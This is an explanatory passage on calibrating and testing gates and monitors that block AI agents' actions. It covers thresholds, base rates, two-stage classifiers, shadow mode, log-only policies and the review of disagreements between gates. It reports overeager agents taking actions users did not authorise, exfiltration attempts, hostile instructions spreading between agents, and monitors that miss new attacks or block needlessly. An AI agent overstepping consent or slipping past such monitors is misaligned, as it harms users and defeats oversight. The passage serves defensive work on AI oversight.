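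Published tests often hide this effect because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that looks for attacks or abnormal behaviour in agents' records. In the test sets that also contained normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. One detector trained for the paper would rank a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. With the same error rates, about 80% would be correct on a test set with equal numbers of attacked and harmless sessions.

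A threshold can be right even when precision is low. At 17% precision, the gate makes 4.8 needless blocks for each harmful action it stops, which is worthwhile if a missed harm is more than 4.8 times as bad as a needless block. But 17% is an average over all blocks. Actions just above the threshold are usually less likely to be harmful than those with the highest scores, so the threshold can be too low even if the gate is worthwhile overall. To set the threshold, the team needs to know what fraction of the actions near it are harmful.

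*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests raising the base rate by checking only high-value decisions. This improves the gate's precision only if the skipped actions include some that the gate would have blocked by mistake. If a team stops checking file reads and the gate never blocked any, the base rate among checked actions goes up, but precision doesn't change because the gate still blocks the same actions.

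### Small rates over a long session

A false positive rate of 0.4% per action can affect many users, because an agent may take hundreds of actions in one session. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless block among *n* harmless actions is

1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a harmless run with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of being blocked at least once. To reduce that chance to 10%, the team would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.05%. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested a monitor set to flag about 5% of harmless model calls and found that stopping at every alarm would halt most harmless episodes.

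However, errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A gate that wrongly blocks one upload will probably wrongly block the next one too, so needless blocks cluster in fewer sessions. Fewer users are then affected, but those who are affected see more needless blocks.

The threshold also affects how often Claude Code stops and turns to a person, which it does after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors were independent, three needless refusals in a row would happen in about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 actions. So when a session reaches the limit, the likely cause is either an agent that keeps trying something harmful or a gate that keeps making the same mistake.

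At the payroll company Gusto, only about 10% of sessions included a refusal, needless or not, so the 55% is not a forecast for Claude Code. If each checked action had a 0.4% chance of being needlessly refused, needless refusals alone would affect 10% of sessions when sessions had about 26 checked actions. Gusto's sessions may be that short, its errors may cluster in a few sessions, or its error rate may be below 0.4%.

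### What a needless block costs

The loss *B* from a needless block depends on what happens afterward. Suppose a missed harm takes 60 minutes to repair. If a needless block ends the session and wastes 30 minutes of work, the gate should block when the probability of harm exceeds 30/90, or 33%. If the agent can carry on and loses only one minute, the threshold falls to 1/61, or 1.6%. So if the agent can continue after a block, a team can use a much lower threshold without making users worse off. Anthropic says that a needless refusal in auto mode requires a single retry, and that a 0.4% rate of needless refusals would be a serious problem in long tasks if each one ended the session.

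A retry helps only if there is some acceptable way to finish the task. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two gates on agents that talk to users and call tools. The first, Tool-Guard, blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked, and 91.7% of the episodes with a block still ended in the correct safe state. The second, a checklist, blocked 32.2% of calls. In 101 of the harmless episodes (8.1%), it never approved a call that the user had authorised, and 100 of those episodes failed. Tool-Guard had no such cases. Since a needless block can delay a task by a minute or make it fail, a team should estimate *B* from both kinds of case. An average recovery rate from one gate may not apply to a stricter one.

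### Testing a stricter or a looser threshold on old actions

If the log contains scores, a team can see which actions another threshold would have blocked. What the team can learn depends on whether that threshold is higher or lower than the one it used. In this invented example, the gate blocked actions that scored above 0.70, and the team has carefully reviewed every action that ran.

| Score | At 0.70 | Outcome | At 0.50 | At 0.85 |
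|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Blocked | Unknown | Blocked | Blocked |
| 0.91 | Blocked | Unknown | Blocked | Blocked |
| 0.82 | Blocked | Unknown | Blocked | **Allowed** |
| 0.74 | Blocked | Unknown | Blocked | **Allowed** |
| 0.66 | Allowed | Harmful | **Blocked** | Allowed |
| 0.55 | Allowed | Harmless | **Blocked** | Allowed |
| 0.42 | Allowed | Harmless | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0.30 | Allowed | Harmless | Allowed | Allowed |
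| 0.17 | Allowed | Harmful | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0.05 | Allowed | Harmless | Allowed | Allowed |

A threshold of 0.50 would have blocked two more actions. Both ran, so the team knows that blocking them would have prevented one harm and stopped one harmless action. If a missed harm is five times as bad as a needless block, the stricter threshold reduces the total loss by 5 − 1 = 4 units. The team can calculate this without knowing the gate's recall, which depends on the four unknown outcomes.

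A threshold of 0.85 would have allowed two more actions. Neither ran, so the log doesn't show whether they were harmful. The change would reduce the total loss by 2 units if both were harmless and increase it by 10 if both were harmful. The team could narrow that range by letting a random sample of blocked actions run.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a real gate that admits an agent's plan if the plan's safety score is at least 0.80, so here a higher threshold is stricter. The paper tests higher thresholds on 979 plans that the gate had admitted. These plans had only four distinct scores, so raising the threshold to 0.805 would reject none of them. Raising it to 0.82 would reject 105, and raising it to 0.90 would reject 316. The paper notes that these plans don't represent all the calls that agents proposed. It also doesn't calculate how much harm or useful work each threshold would have prevented,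 which would require the outcomes of those 316 plans.

Even a stricter threshold can be hard to judge when one action leads to another. If the gate had blocked the action that scored 0.66, the agent might have done something else, and some of the later actions in the log might never have happened. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) deals with this by replaying saved verdicts in order and stopping each episode at its first block. When its initial guard blocked at risk level 2 instead of level 4, the attack success rate fell from 19.6% to 3.2%, while the share of harmless episodes with a needless block rose from 3.6% to 14.6%. Stopping at the first block avoids guessing what the agent would have done next, but it leaves out any recovery after the block.

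### Two stages instead of one threshold

The two stages of Anthropic's classifier receive the same input except for the final instruction. The first stage is biased towards blocking, and the second reasons only about the actions the first has flagged. Anthropic reports that most actions pass the first stage, so most don't require the reasoning step.

| | Harmless actions blocked, real traffic | Overeager actions missed, real cases | Exfiltration attempts missed, synthetic cases |
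|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it cannot reduce the number of misses. It releases about 95% of the harmless actions it receives and about 11% of the overeager ones.

The better choice depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a needless block. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, using the first stage alone would stop 104 more harmful actions per million than using both, but it would also block about 81,000 more harmless ones, or about 780 needless blocks for each extra harm prevented. In the invented figures above, a missed harm is 5 times as bad as a needless block for local branches and 1,200 times as bad for server branches. A team using those figures would want both stages for local branches and the first stage alone for server branches, if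 the error rates were the same for both kinds of branch. The comparison is rough because a difference of 10.4 percentage points on 52 cases is only about five cases.

The first stage alone would also disrupt long sessions. If it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, with independent errors, about a quarter of sessions with 200 harmless actions would reach 20 refusals, when Claude Code hands over to a person. A needless block would then be much more disruptive than one retry, so a team couldn't use the strict first stage for everything and still count on a low *B*.

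A second stage can also be more cautious than Anthropic's. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a second reviewer released 23 of 73 harmless calls that the first check had flagged, but only 1 of 238 malicious ones. It removed far fewer needless blocks than Anthropic's second stage did. The malicious calls in that study came from attacks. An overeager agent's mistakes are harder to tell from authorised work because the agent is trying to do what the user wants.

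### When the gate misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A lower threshold would correct these errors only if the classifier assigned lower confidence to mistaken findings of consent than to correct ones.

Suppose a gate calculates the risk of unauthorised harm as

danger × (1 − confidence that the user consented)

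A user writes "clean up the PR", and the agent proposes to overwrite the history of a shared branch. The gate rates the danger at 0.9 and its confidence that the user consented at 0.8, so the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. If another user explicitly asks for the same command and the gate's confidence is 0.98, the score is 0.018, and a threshold of 0.10 separates the two actions. But if the gate's confidence in the explicit request is also only 0.8, both actions score 0.18, and no threshold can block one and allow the other.

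Anthropic's two stages partly test whether stricter blocking would catch more overeager actions, because the first stage judges the same input more strictly. The full pipeline misses 17% of overeager actions. The first stage flags about 60% of these misses (10.4 of the 17 percentage points) before the second stage releases them, so stricter blocking could catch that share. The other 40% get past the first stage too. But the first stage also blocks 21 times as many harmless actions as the full pipeline, so it probably catches most of the extra cases by blocking dangerous commands more often in general, not by judging consent better. Unlike the second stage, it produces no written reasoning, so lowering a numerical threshold might work better or worse than this comparison suggests.

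Anthropic says it has also tried rewording the classifier's prompt and found no version that was better overall. In the cases it describes, the evidence about consent was in the user's messages, so a model that interpreted them more accurately could classify these actions correctly without blocking more authorised ones.

Sometimes the gate doesn't receive the evidence it needs. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves that if two situations look identical to a gate but only one is authorised, no rule based on what the gate receives can judge both correctly. Xiao built 64 such pairs, with identical messages but different company policies. A gate that ignored the policy got half of the 128 cases right, and one that used it got them all right. An override in Codex supplies this kind of missing information. OpenAI limits the approval to that exact action, so the override doesn't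 make the reviewer more likely to allow other actions.

### One adjustable threshold for several services

Asking the user is another way to handle unclear consent. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to decide whether to execute an action, ask a person or refuse. They collected tasks on real software for email, ticketing, health records and other office work, which they ran on their own servers with invented data. Two language models labelled the actions, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

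The model gives each of the three options a probability. If refusal is the most likely, the gate refuses, and no setting can change that. Otherwise it calculates

*q* = P(execute) / ( P(execute) + P(ask) )

and runs the action if *q* is at least *τ*. A higher *τ* therefore means more questions. An operator can change *τ* without retraining the model. At the overall setting of 0.68, the gate asked needlessly about 5.1% of the actions that it should have run, and ran 5.0% of those that it should have asked about.

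Chen and colleagues also found balanced thresholds of 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. They interpreted this as riskier services settling at more cautious thresholds. However, they chose each threshold to minimise the sum of the two error rates, which doesn't account for how much harm each error does. The differences therefore come from how the model's scores are distributed on each service, and an operator who considers a leaked password worse than a misfiled ticket still has to adjust the thresholds to reflect that.

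Adding the two rates also sets how much a missed question counts relative to a needless one, and this ratio depends on how often actions need a question. In the test set, about half of them did. In real use, perhaps one in 100 does, so giving both rates equal weight makes one missed question count as much as 99 needless ones. That might suit a password manager, but the operator should choose this weighting deliberately.

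In a separate check, the researchers chose *τ* using data held out from both training and testing. This gave a threshold of 0.65, with similar results on the test set. On an email service new to the model, the same threshold produced needless questions in 14.0% of cases instead of 4.6%, and missed questions in 9.7% instead of 5.1%. The threshold therefore worked much better on new actions in familiar services than on a new service.

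### A threshold set from legitimate traffic

Harmless examples are plentiful, so a team may use them alone to choose its threshold, picking the lowest one that produces acceptably few false alarms. Xiao tested this method on a classifier designed to detect hostile instructions passing from one agent to another. The classifier compares an agent's reply with the emails the agent has read and raises an alert if they are too similar.

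For each of two agent models, he took 192 legitimate replies and set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, so that at most three replies (less than 2%) could trigger false alarms. Neither set produced any. He then applied the thresholds to 192 new legitimate replies per model, with different request wording and email formats. The classifier raised false alarms on 15 of one model's replies (7.8%) and 69 of the other's (36%).

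Chance can't explain this, because with no false alarms among 192 independent replies, the true rate would probably be below 1.6%. The new replies covered the same four kinds of task but came from a different population. In an earlier experiment, where the calibration and test replies shared request templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms on the test replies.

The higher, calibrated threshold also reduced the number of harmful replies the classifier detected. It caught only one of the 19 replies that passed a working instruction on to later agents, down from 11 at the default threshold. Many legitimate replies quoted an email at the user's request, and these scored higher than most of the harmful ones. Choosing a threshold from harmless traffic controls only the false positive rate, so a team needs separate harmful cases to measure recall at that threshold.

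Harmful actions that nobody has noticed can also make a threshold set this way too high. Suppose the ten highest-scoring examples in a supposedly legitimate set were really harmful. Xiao's rule would put the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, and the gate would allow actions that score like the lower seven of those ten.

### When users, agents or attacks change

Each of these data sets supports a threshold for the conditions in which someone collected it.

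| Data set | If users or their tasks change | If the agent changes | If the attacks change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao's 192 legitimate replies per model | False alarms rose from none to 7.8% and 36% | He set a separate threshold for each model, so neither covers a third | The set contains no attacks and can't show recall |
| Anthropic's 10,000 calls by employees | Customers may do work that looks riskier to the classifier | A new agent may propose different harmless actions | The set can't show recall |
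| Anthropic's 52 overeager actions | Other users may express consent differently | A new agent may overstep in other ways | The set covers an agent's own overreach, not deliberate attacks |
| Chen and colleagues' held-out development data | Both error rates rose on the unfamiliar email service | Needless questions ranged from 4.8% to 9.9% across four agent set-ups | *τ* can't turn a missed refusal into a refusal |

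A threshold can fail with new tools, just as it can with new users. Abbasi and colleagues found that thresholds set on training data failed on test sessions with tools absent from that data. A company that connects its agent to a new payment service should therefore treat the old threshold as untested for payments, even if the gate, the agent and the users are the same.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines what happens when an agent changes but the reference data don't, by comparing the old reference with one rebuilt from the changed agent's successful runs. It also recommends choosing the threshold from the number of alerts that staff can handle, because most alerts will be false at realistic failure rates. That keeps the workload manageable, but how much harm gets through then depends on the size of the staff. If the team can handle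 50 alerts a day and the cost rule calls for 200, the team can estimate the added harm from the shortage.

Frequent recalibration on harmless traffic can hide a decline in recall. Suppose a team resets its threshold every week so that the gate blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If new attacks score lower than old ones, recall falls while the false positive rate stays at 0.4%, and users notice nothing. The team will detect the decline only if it also scores recent harmful cases each week.

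## Running a check in shadow mode before enforcing it

A threshold that works on old actions may fail on new ones. A team can check this by running the candidate gate in shadow mode, on live actions but without enforcing its decisions. Because the gate receives real production inputs, the team also finds out about missing context, slow answers and new kinds of work.

Doctors call shadow mode a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting a type of kidney blockage in infants. In development, the model's AUC was 0.90, meaning it ranked a random affected infant above a random unaffected one 90% of the time. On live patients, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for these shifts, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets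 of live patients.

Replay runs the candidate check on past actions, and shadow mode runs it on current ones, but neither lets it block anything. In a limited enforcing rollout, the candidate's decisions take effect for a small share of users or tasks. In a randomized comparison, tasks are randomly assigned to either the candidate or the existing gate.

| Method | Outcome of an action the candidate would block | Agent's reaction to the block | Change in users' behaviour |
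|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Known only if the action ran at the time | Not visible | Not visible |
| Shadow mode | Observable if the existing gate lets the action run | Not visible | Not visible |
| Limited enforcing rollout | Unknown, because the candidate stops the action | Visible | Visible, but it may have other causes |
| Randomized comparison | Unknown for single actions, but the team can compare total harm between groups | Visible, with a comparison group | Measurable against a comparison group |

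How an agent reacts to a refusal can affect whether it completes its task. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a rule-based gate on a public set of simulated tasks. Agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without the gate, 70.9% when it explained its refusals and 68.9% when it refused without explanation. Only the drop from 72.7% to 68.9% was statistically significant. In shadow mode, the two versions of the gate would have produced the same log, because the agent would not have seen either kind of refusal.

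*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared a gate that only observed with one that enforced, using six models. Enforcement reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted forbidden calls at the same rate in both conditions. That rate was the share of sessions with any forbidden attempt, and an agent discovered the gate only after making one, so the result doesn't show whether agents change course after a block. They may well do so, in which case the second and later flags in a shadow session may be for actions the agent would not have attempted under enforcement.

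Users can also change their behavior in response to a check in shadow mode if they see its results. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that shows users their usage while new limits are in shadow mode. A user who sees they are near a limit may cut back, and the log will then understate how often the limit would have blocked people. In a silent trial, clinicians don't see the predictions, so the predictions can't affect care.

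### Log-only for one policy or for all of them

AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service, offers both of the main arrangements. Its gateway passes an agent's calls to outside tools, and a policy engine decides which calls to allow. A call runs only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that a team can set either the whole engine or a single policy to log-only. When the whole engine is in log-only mode, the gateway enforces none of its decisions, including those of policies marked as active. The gateway still enforces the other policies when only one is in log-only mode.

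Suppose an active policy forbids all deletions on a server, and the team is testing a new policy that forbids any call with a risk score above 0.70. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Calls in one week | Only the new policy is log-only | The whole engine is log-only |
|---|---|---|
| 300 server deletions that both policies would stop | Stopped, outcome unknown | Run |
| 50 server deletions that only the old policy would stop | Stopped, outcome unknown | Run |
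| 100 other calls that only the new policy would stop | Run | Run |

If only the new policy is in log-only mode, the team can find out how many of the 100 calls did harm, but not what the 350 deletions would have done, because the old policy still blocks them. That is enough to decide whether to add the new policy. To decide whether to replace the old policy, the team also needs to know what the 50 deletions that would start to run would do. The team could find out by setting the whole engine to log-only, but this would let all 350 deletions run, which is acceptable on a disposable copy of the server but rarely on the real one.

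AgentCore counts how often a log-only policy matches a call (400 times here) and how often it would have changed the decision (100 times). AWS calls the second number the key signal for promotion to enforcement, since a sustained zero means that enforcing the policy wouldn't block current traffic. A zero can also mean that the policy adds nothing to the existing ones.

These counts can mislead when a team tests several policies at once, because AgentCore compares each log-only policy with the active ones but not with the other log-only ones. If two new policies would each block the same 100 calls, their counts add up to 200, but enforcing both blocks only 100 calls. Or suppose one new policy permits a payment tool and another forbids large payments. While both are in log-only mode, AgentCore still denies every payment by default, so the second policy's count is zero even though it may block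 payments once both are active.

Log-only mode can also help a team choose a threshold. For teams without labelled data, AWS suggests classifying samples from score ranges such as 0 to 0.2, 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.8 to 1.0. A team should also sample scores from 0.7 to 0.8, which those ranges skip, because raising the example threshold of 0.7 slightly would affect the scores just above it first.

### Twenty-six days without an alarm

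*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an observer for a system of agents that writes daily reports and analyses. The observer reads finished output instead of checking actions, so it isn't a gate. It looks for errors that the system has turned into plausible text, such as an analysis of a "crisis" based on a captured error page. It checks each report against five fixed rules and uses a language model to examine only what they flag.

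The observer raised a false alarm on its first day in production. About ten sources used the same star-rating field, and one rule wrongly flagged the repetition as filler. The alarm would have recurred every day. Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the observer then ran in shadow mode for 26 days without raising an alarm.

If days are independent, 26 days without an alarm put a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the daily chance of an alarm (0.89²⁶ ≈ 0.05), so the observer could still raise one about every nine days. More importantly, the 26 days provide no evidence about misses, because an observer that had stopped working would have produced the same record. In a separate test, the rules caught all six known failures that Wu had based them on but none of four new ones. The language model can't catch the failures that the rules miss, because they never reach it.

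Wu wrote down three conditions for enforcement before reading the shadow data. The observer must have no uncorrected systematic false alarms, make almost no calls to the language model on quiet days, and have either caught a real failure or gone through the period without alarms. Setting the conditions in advance makes it harder for developers to rationalize deploying their own detector. But an observer that does nothing would meet all three, so a team should add a condition that it would fail, such as catching seeded cases sent through the live system.

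Seeded cases would also help reveal faulty connections, and Wu found two. Before the switch to enforcement, Wu discovered that the program that started the observer never loaded the file containing the enforcement setting, so changing the setting would have had no effect. On the first day of enforcement, the observer's findings arrived too late to lower the quality scores as intended, although the reports described the findings as integrated. The observer again raised no alarm during 12 recorded days of enforcement, so Wu reports its precision as undefined rather than 100%.

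### A staged rollout at Uber

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber changes the policies of a check on its customer-facing agents. The check compares users' messages and agents' final responses with a list of what each agent is for. It doesn't inspect tool calls, but the same procedure for changing policies would suit a gate that does.

1. The team makes a fixed copy of the candidate policy and tests it on clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of real traffic. It must meet standards set in advance on all three.
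2. A person who didn't propose the change reviews it.
3. The candidate runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and the team examines where it disagrees with the active policy.
4. The candidate enforces its decisions in a limited rollout.
5. It becomes the active policy. If a problem appears during the rollout, the team stops and keeps or restores the previous policy.

The same copy of a policy goes through every stage. If the team wants to improve a policy that is in shadow mode, it edits a new copy and starts again, so Uber enforces the same policy it tested. The shadow stage can reveal that a policy would refuse a common request, while the limited rollout can show how customers respond to the refusal, such as by rephrasing the request or giving up.

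### Reading the disagreements

Two gates usually make the same decision on nearly every action, so reviewers can compare them by judging only the actions where they differ. In one invented example, a candidate gate runs in shadow mode on 50,000 actions.

| | Candidate blocks | Candidate allows |
|---|---|---|
| Existing gate blocks | 180 | 70 |
| Existing gate allows | 130 | 49,620 |

The gates disagree on 200 actions. At two minutes each, reviewing these takes less than 7 hours, while reviewing all 50,000 would take nearly 1,700. Suppose that the reviewers reach these judgements:

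| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 130 that only the candidate would block | 30 | 100 |
| 70 that only the existing gate blocks | 10 | 60 |

The candidate would stop 30 − 10 = 20 more harmful actions and make 100 − 60 = 40 more needless blocks. It is the better gate if missing a harmful action is more than twice as bad as making a needless block. If the two gates were equally good at catching harm, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance in only about two of every thousand comparisons.

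The judgements about the 70 are less reliable, because those actions never ran. If the team can't trust those judgements at all, the candidate could let through anywhere from 30 fewer harmful actions to 40 more.

The disagreements show which gate is better but not how often both are wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 180 actions that both gates blocked were harmful. If none of the 49,620 actions that both allowed were harmful, the existing gate has a recall of 79% (110 of 140) and the candidate 93% (130 of 140). If 500 of those allowed actions were harmful, recall is 17% for the existing gate and 20% for the candidate. The candidate catches 20 more harmful actions in both cases, but in the second case neither gate is good enough.

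Medical screening has the same difficulty. *Can the diagnostic accuracy of newborn eye screening for congenital cataract…* (Allen, Bain and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to give 140,000 babies two tests for a condition that affects about one in 3,000. The researchers can compare the tests early, using the babies with only one abnormal result. To estimate how many cases each test misses, they must wait at least six months and search hospital records for cataracts in babies who passed both. An expert also reviews images of 10% of the eyes that passed both tests.

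*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* avoids that wait by assuming that almost nobody with three negative tests has the disease. A team can't safely make the same assumption about actions allowed by two gates that receive the same input. In Anthropic's experiment, even a person and a classifier missed the same 110 of 1,053 dangerous commands. So the team should also review a random sample of the agreements. If reviewers examined 3,000 of the 49,620 agreements in the example above and found none harmful, up to about 50 of the 49,620 could still be harmful. The candidate's recall would then be at least about 68%, leaving aside uncertainty in the other judgements.

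Pal and colleagues use a stronger model to judge interactions without seeing the guardrail's decision. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree. Pal and colleagues do not count a disagreement with either the judge or the active policy as an error until someone has reviewed it.

*Owner-Harm* (2026) shows why reviewers shouldn't know which gate made which decision. A gate called Nous ran in shadow mode for at least 11 days beside an older rule-based gate, and the two agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the rules had allowed, and the review of a sample confirmed that these were harmful. It also flagged 4 harmless calls. Those 161 calls account for all the disagreement, so Nous apparently never allowed a call that the rules blocked. However, the paper acknowledges that the reviewer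 was the system's developer and knew Nous's verdicts. Mixing flagged calls with ordinary ones and hiding both gates' verdicts would have made the 157 much stronger evidence.

Some gates can also send an action to a person for review, which creates more kinds of disagreement. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) suggest listing the newly allowed, newly reviewed and newly denied cases before a policy takes effect. The newly allowed cases deserve attention first, because wrongly allowing an action can do damage as soon as the policy is live.

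### Agreement with people as a pass mark

When people approve most prompts, a high rate of agreement with their decisions is not enough reason to accept a candidate gate. Claude Code's users approved 97% of prompts in August 2026, so a gate that allowed everything would have matched their decisions 97% of the time.

If a gate is scored by how often it agrees with human decisions, a perfect gate can score lower than one that approves everything. Suppose 400 of 10,000 prompts deserve rejection, and people reject 100 of those and 200 acceptable ones. People then approve 97% of the prompts, so a gate that approves everything agrees with them 97% of the time. A perfect gate agrees with them 95% of the time, because it rejects the 300 bad prompts they approved and approves the 200 acceptable ones they rejected.

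| | Disagreements with people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gate that allows everything | 100 + 200 = 300 | 97% |
| Gate that is always right | 300 + 200 = 500 | 95% |

The gate that allows everything and the perfect gate both disagree with people on the 200 acceptable prompts that people rejected. The gate that allows everything also disagrees with them on the bad prompts they caught, while the perfect gate also disagrees on the bad prompts they missed. The perfect gate therefore gets a lower agreement score whenever people miss more bad prompts than they catch. Anthropic's paid testers missed about six times as many dangerous commands as they caught.

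Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would give the first gate a score of 0, showing that it agrees with the human decisions no more than chance would. But the perfect gate would score only about 0.26, while one that copied every human mistake would score 1. High agreement with an older gate can be just as uninformative. Nous agreed with the old rules on 99.47% of calls but caught only 4 of 27 attacks on AgentDojo, the public set of simulated tasks.

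Before using reviewers' decisions as a standard, a team can test how well the reviewers catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes showing reviewers some proposed actions that contain a material error, with software blocking those actions even if a reviewer approves them. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If reviewers catch most of the planted errors, their decisions are useful labels. Otherwise, the team should compare the candidate check with carefully reviewed cases.

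### When to start, stop or give up

In shadow mode, harmful actions run unless another layer stops them. In the example with 50,000 actions, 30 harmful actions that the candidate would have blocked went ahead. If the developer's judgement of Nous's flags was right, 157 harmful calls ran during its trial, or up to about 14 a day. A team accepts this to avoid disrupting work with an untested check, so it should decide whether to enforce the check once it has the evidence it needs.

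Before starting a shadow run, the team should make sure that the existing gate, the sandbox or a fixed rule stops any action that could cause harm the team couldn't repair. The candidate check should already have passed a replay test, including the list of requests it must allow. The team then freezes the candidate's version, sends a few seeded cases through the live system to confirm that the candidate's decisions reach the log, and tests the switch to enforcement on a disposable copy. It also writes down how much worse a missed harm is than a needless block, who will review disagreements, and what results would lead to enforcement.

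The shadow period should end when the evidence is good enough, not after a fixed number of quiet days. The team needs enough reviewed disagreements to tell which gate is better, a reviewed sample of agreements, and results on seeded cases. The traffic also has to include the work that matters. Two weeks without a software release, for example, provide little evidence about release days. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that silent trials in medicine also measure delays, missing data and how often patients fall outside what the model can handle. For a gate, the equivalents are timeouts, incomplete context and unfamiliar tools.

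It is also useful to set a latest date for ending shadow mode. Wu mentions earlier defences that stayed in shadow mode indefinitely because the operators were too cautious to switch them on. If the candidate in the example is better and the team handles 50,000 actions a week, each week of delay lets through 20 harmful actions that switching to the candidate would have prevented.

The team should abandon the trial if the candidate blocks something on the must-allow list or raises more flags than people can review. It should restart the trial if it changes the candidate, and usually if it changes the agent or the existing gate, because the earlier disagreements came from a different pair of systems. If the shadow log reveals serious harm that is happening now, such as an agent sending passwords to an outside address, the team shouldn't wait for the rest of the evidence. It can enforce the one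 policy that covers the problem, which takes effect within seconds in AgentCore, and continue to test the others.

A candidate that passes in shadow mode should move to a limited rollout with enforcement before full deployment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises full deployment only after the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to switch back. During the limited rollout, the team can measure whether agents find an acceptable route after a block, how many tasks fail, and whether users turn the gate off, none of which it could measure in shadow mode.
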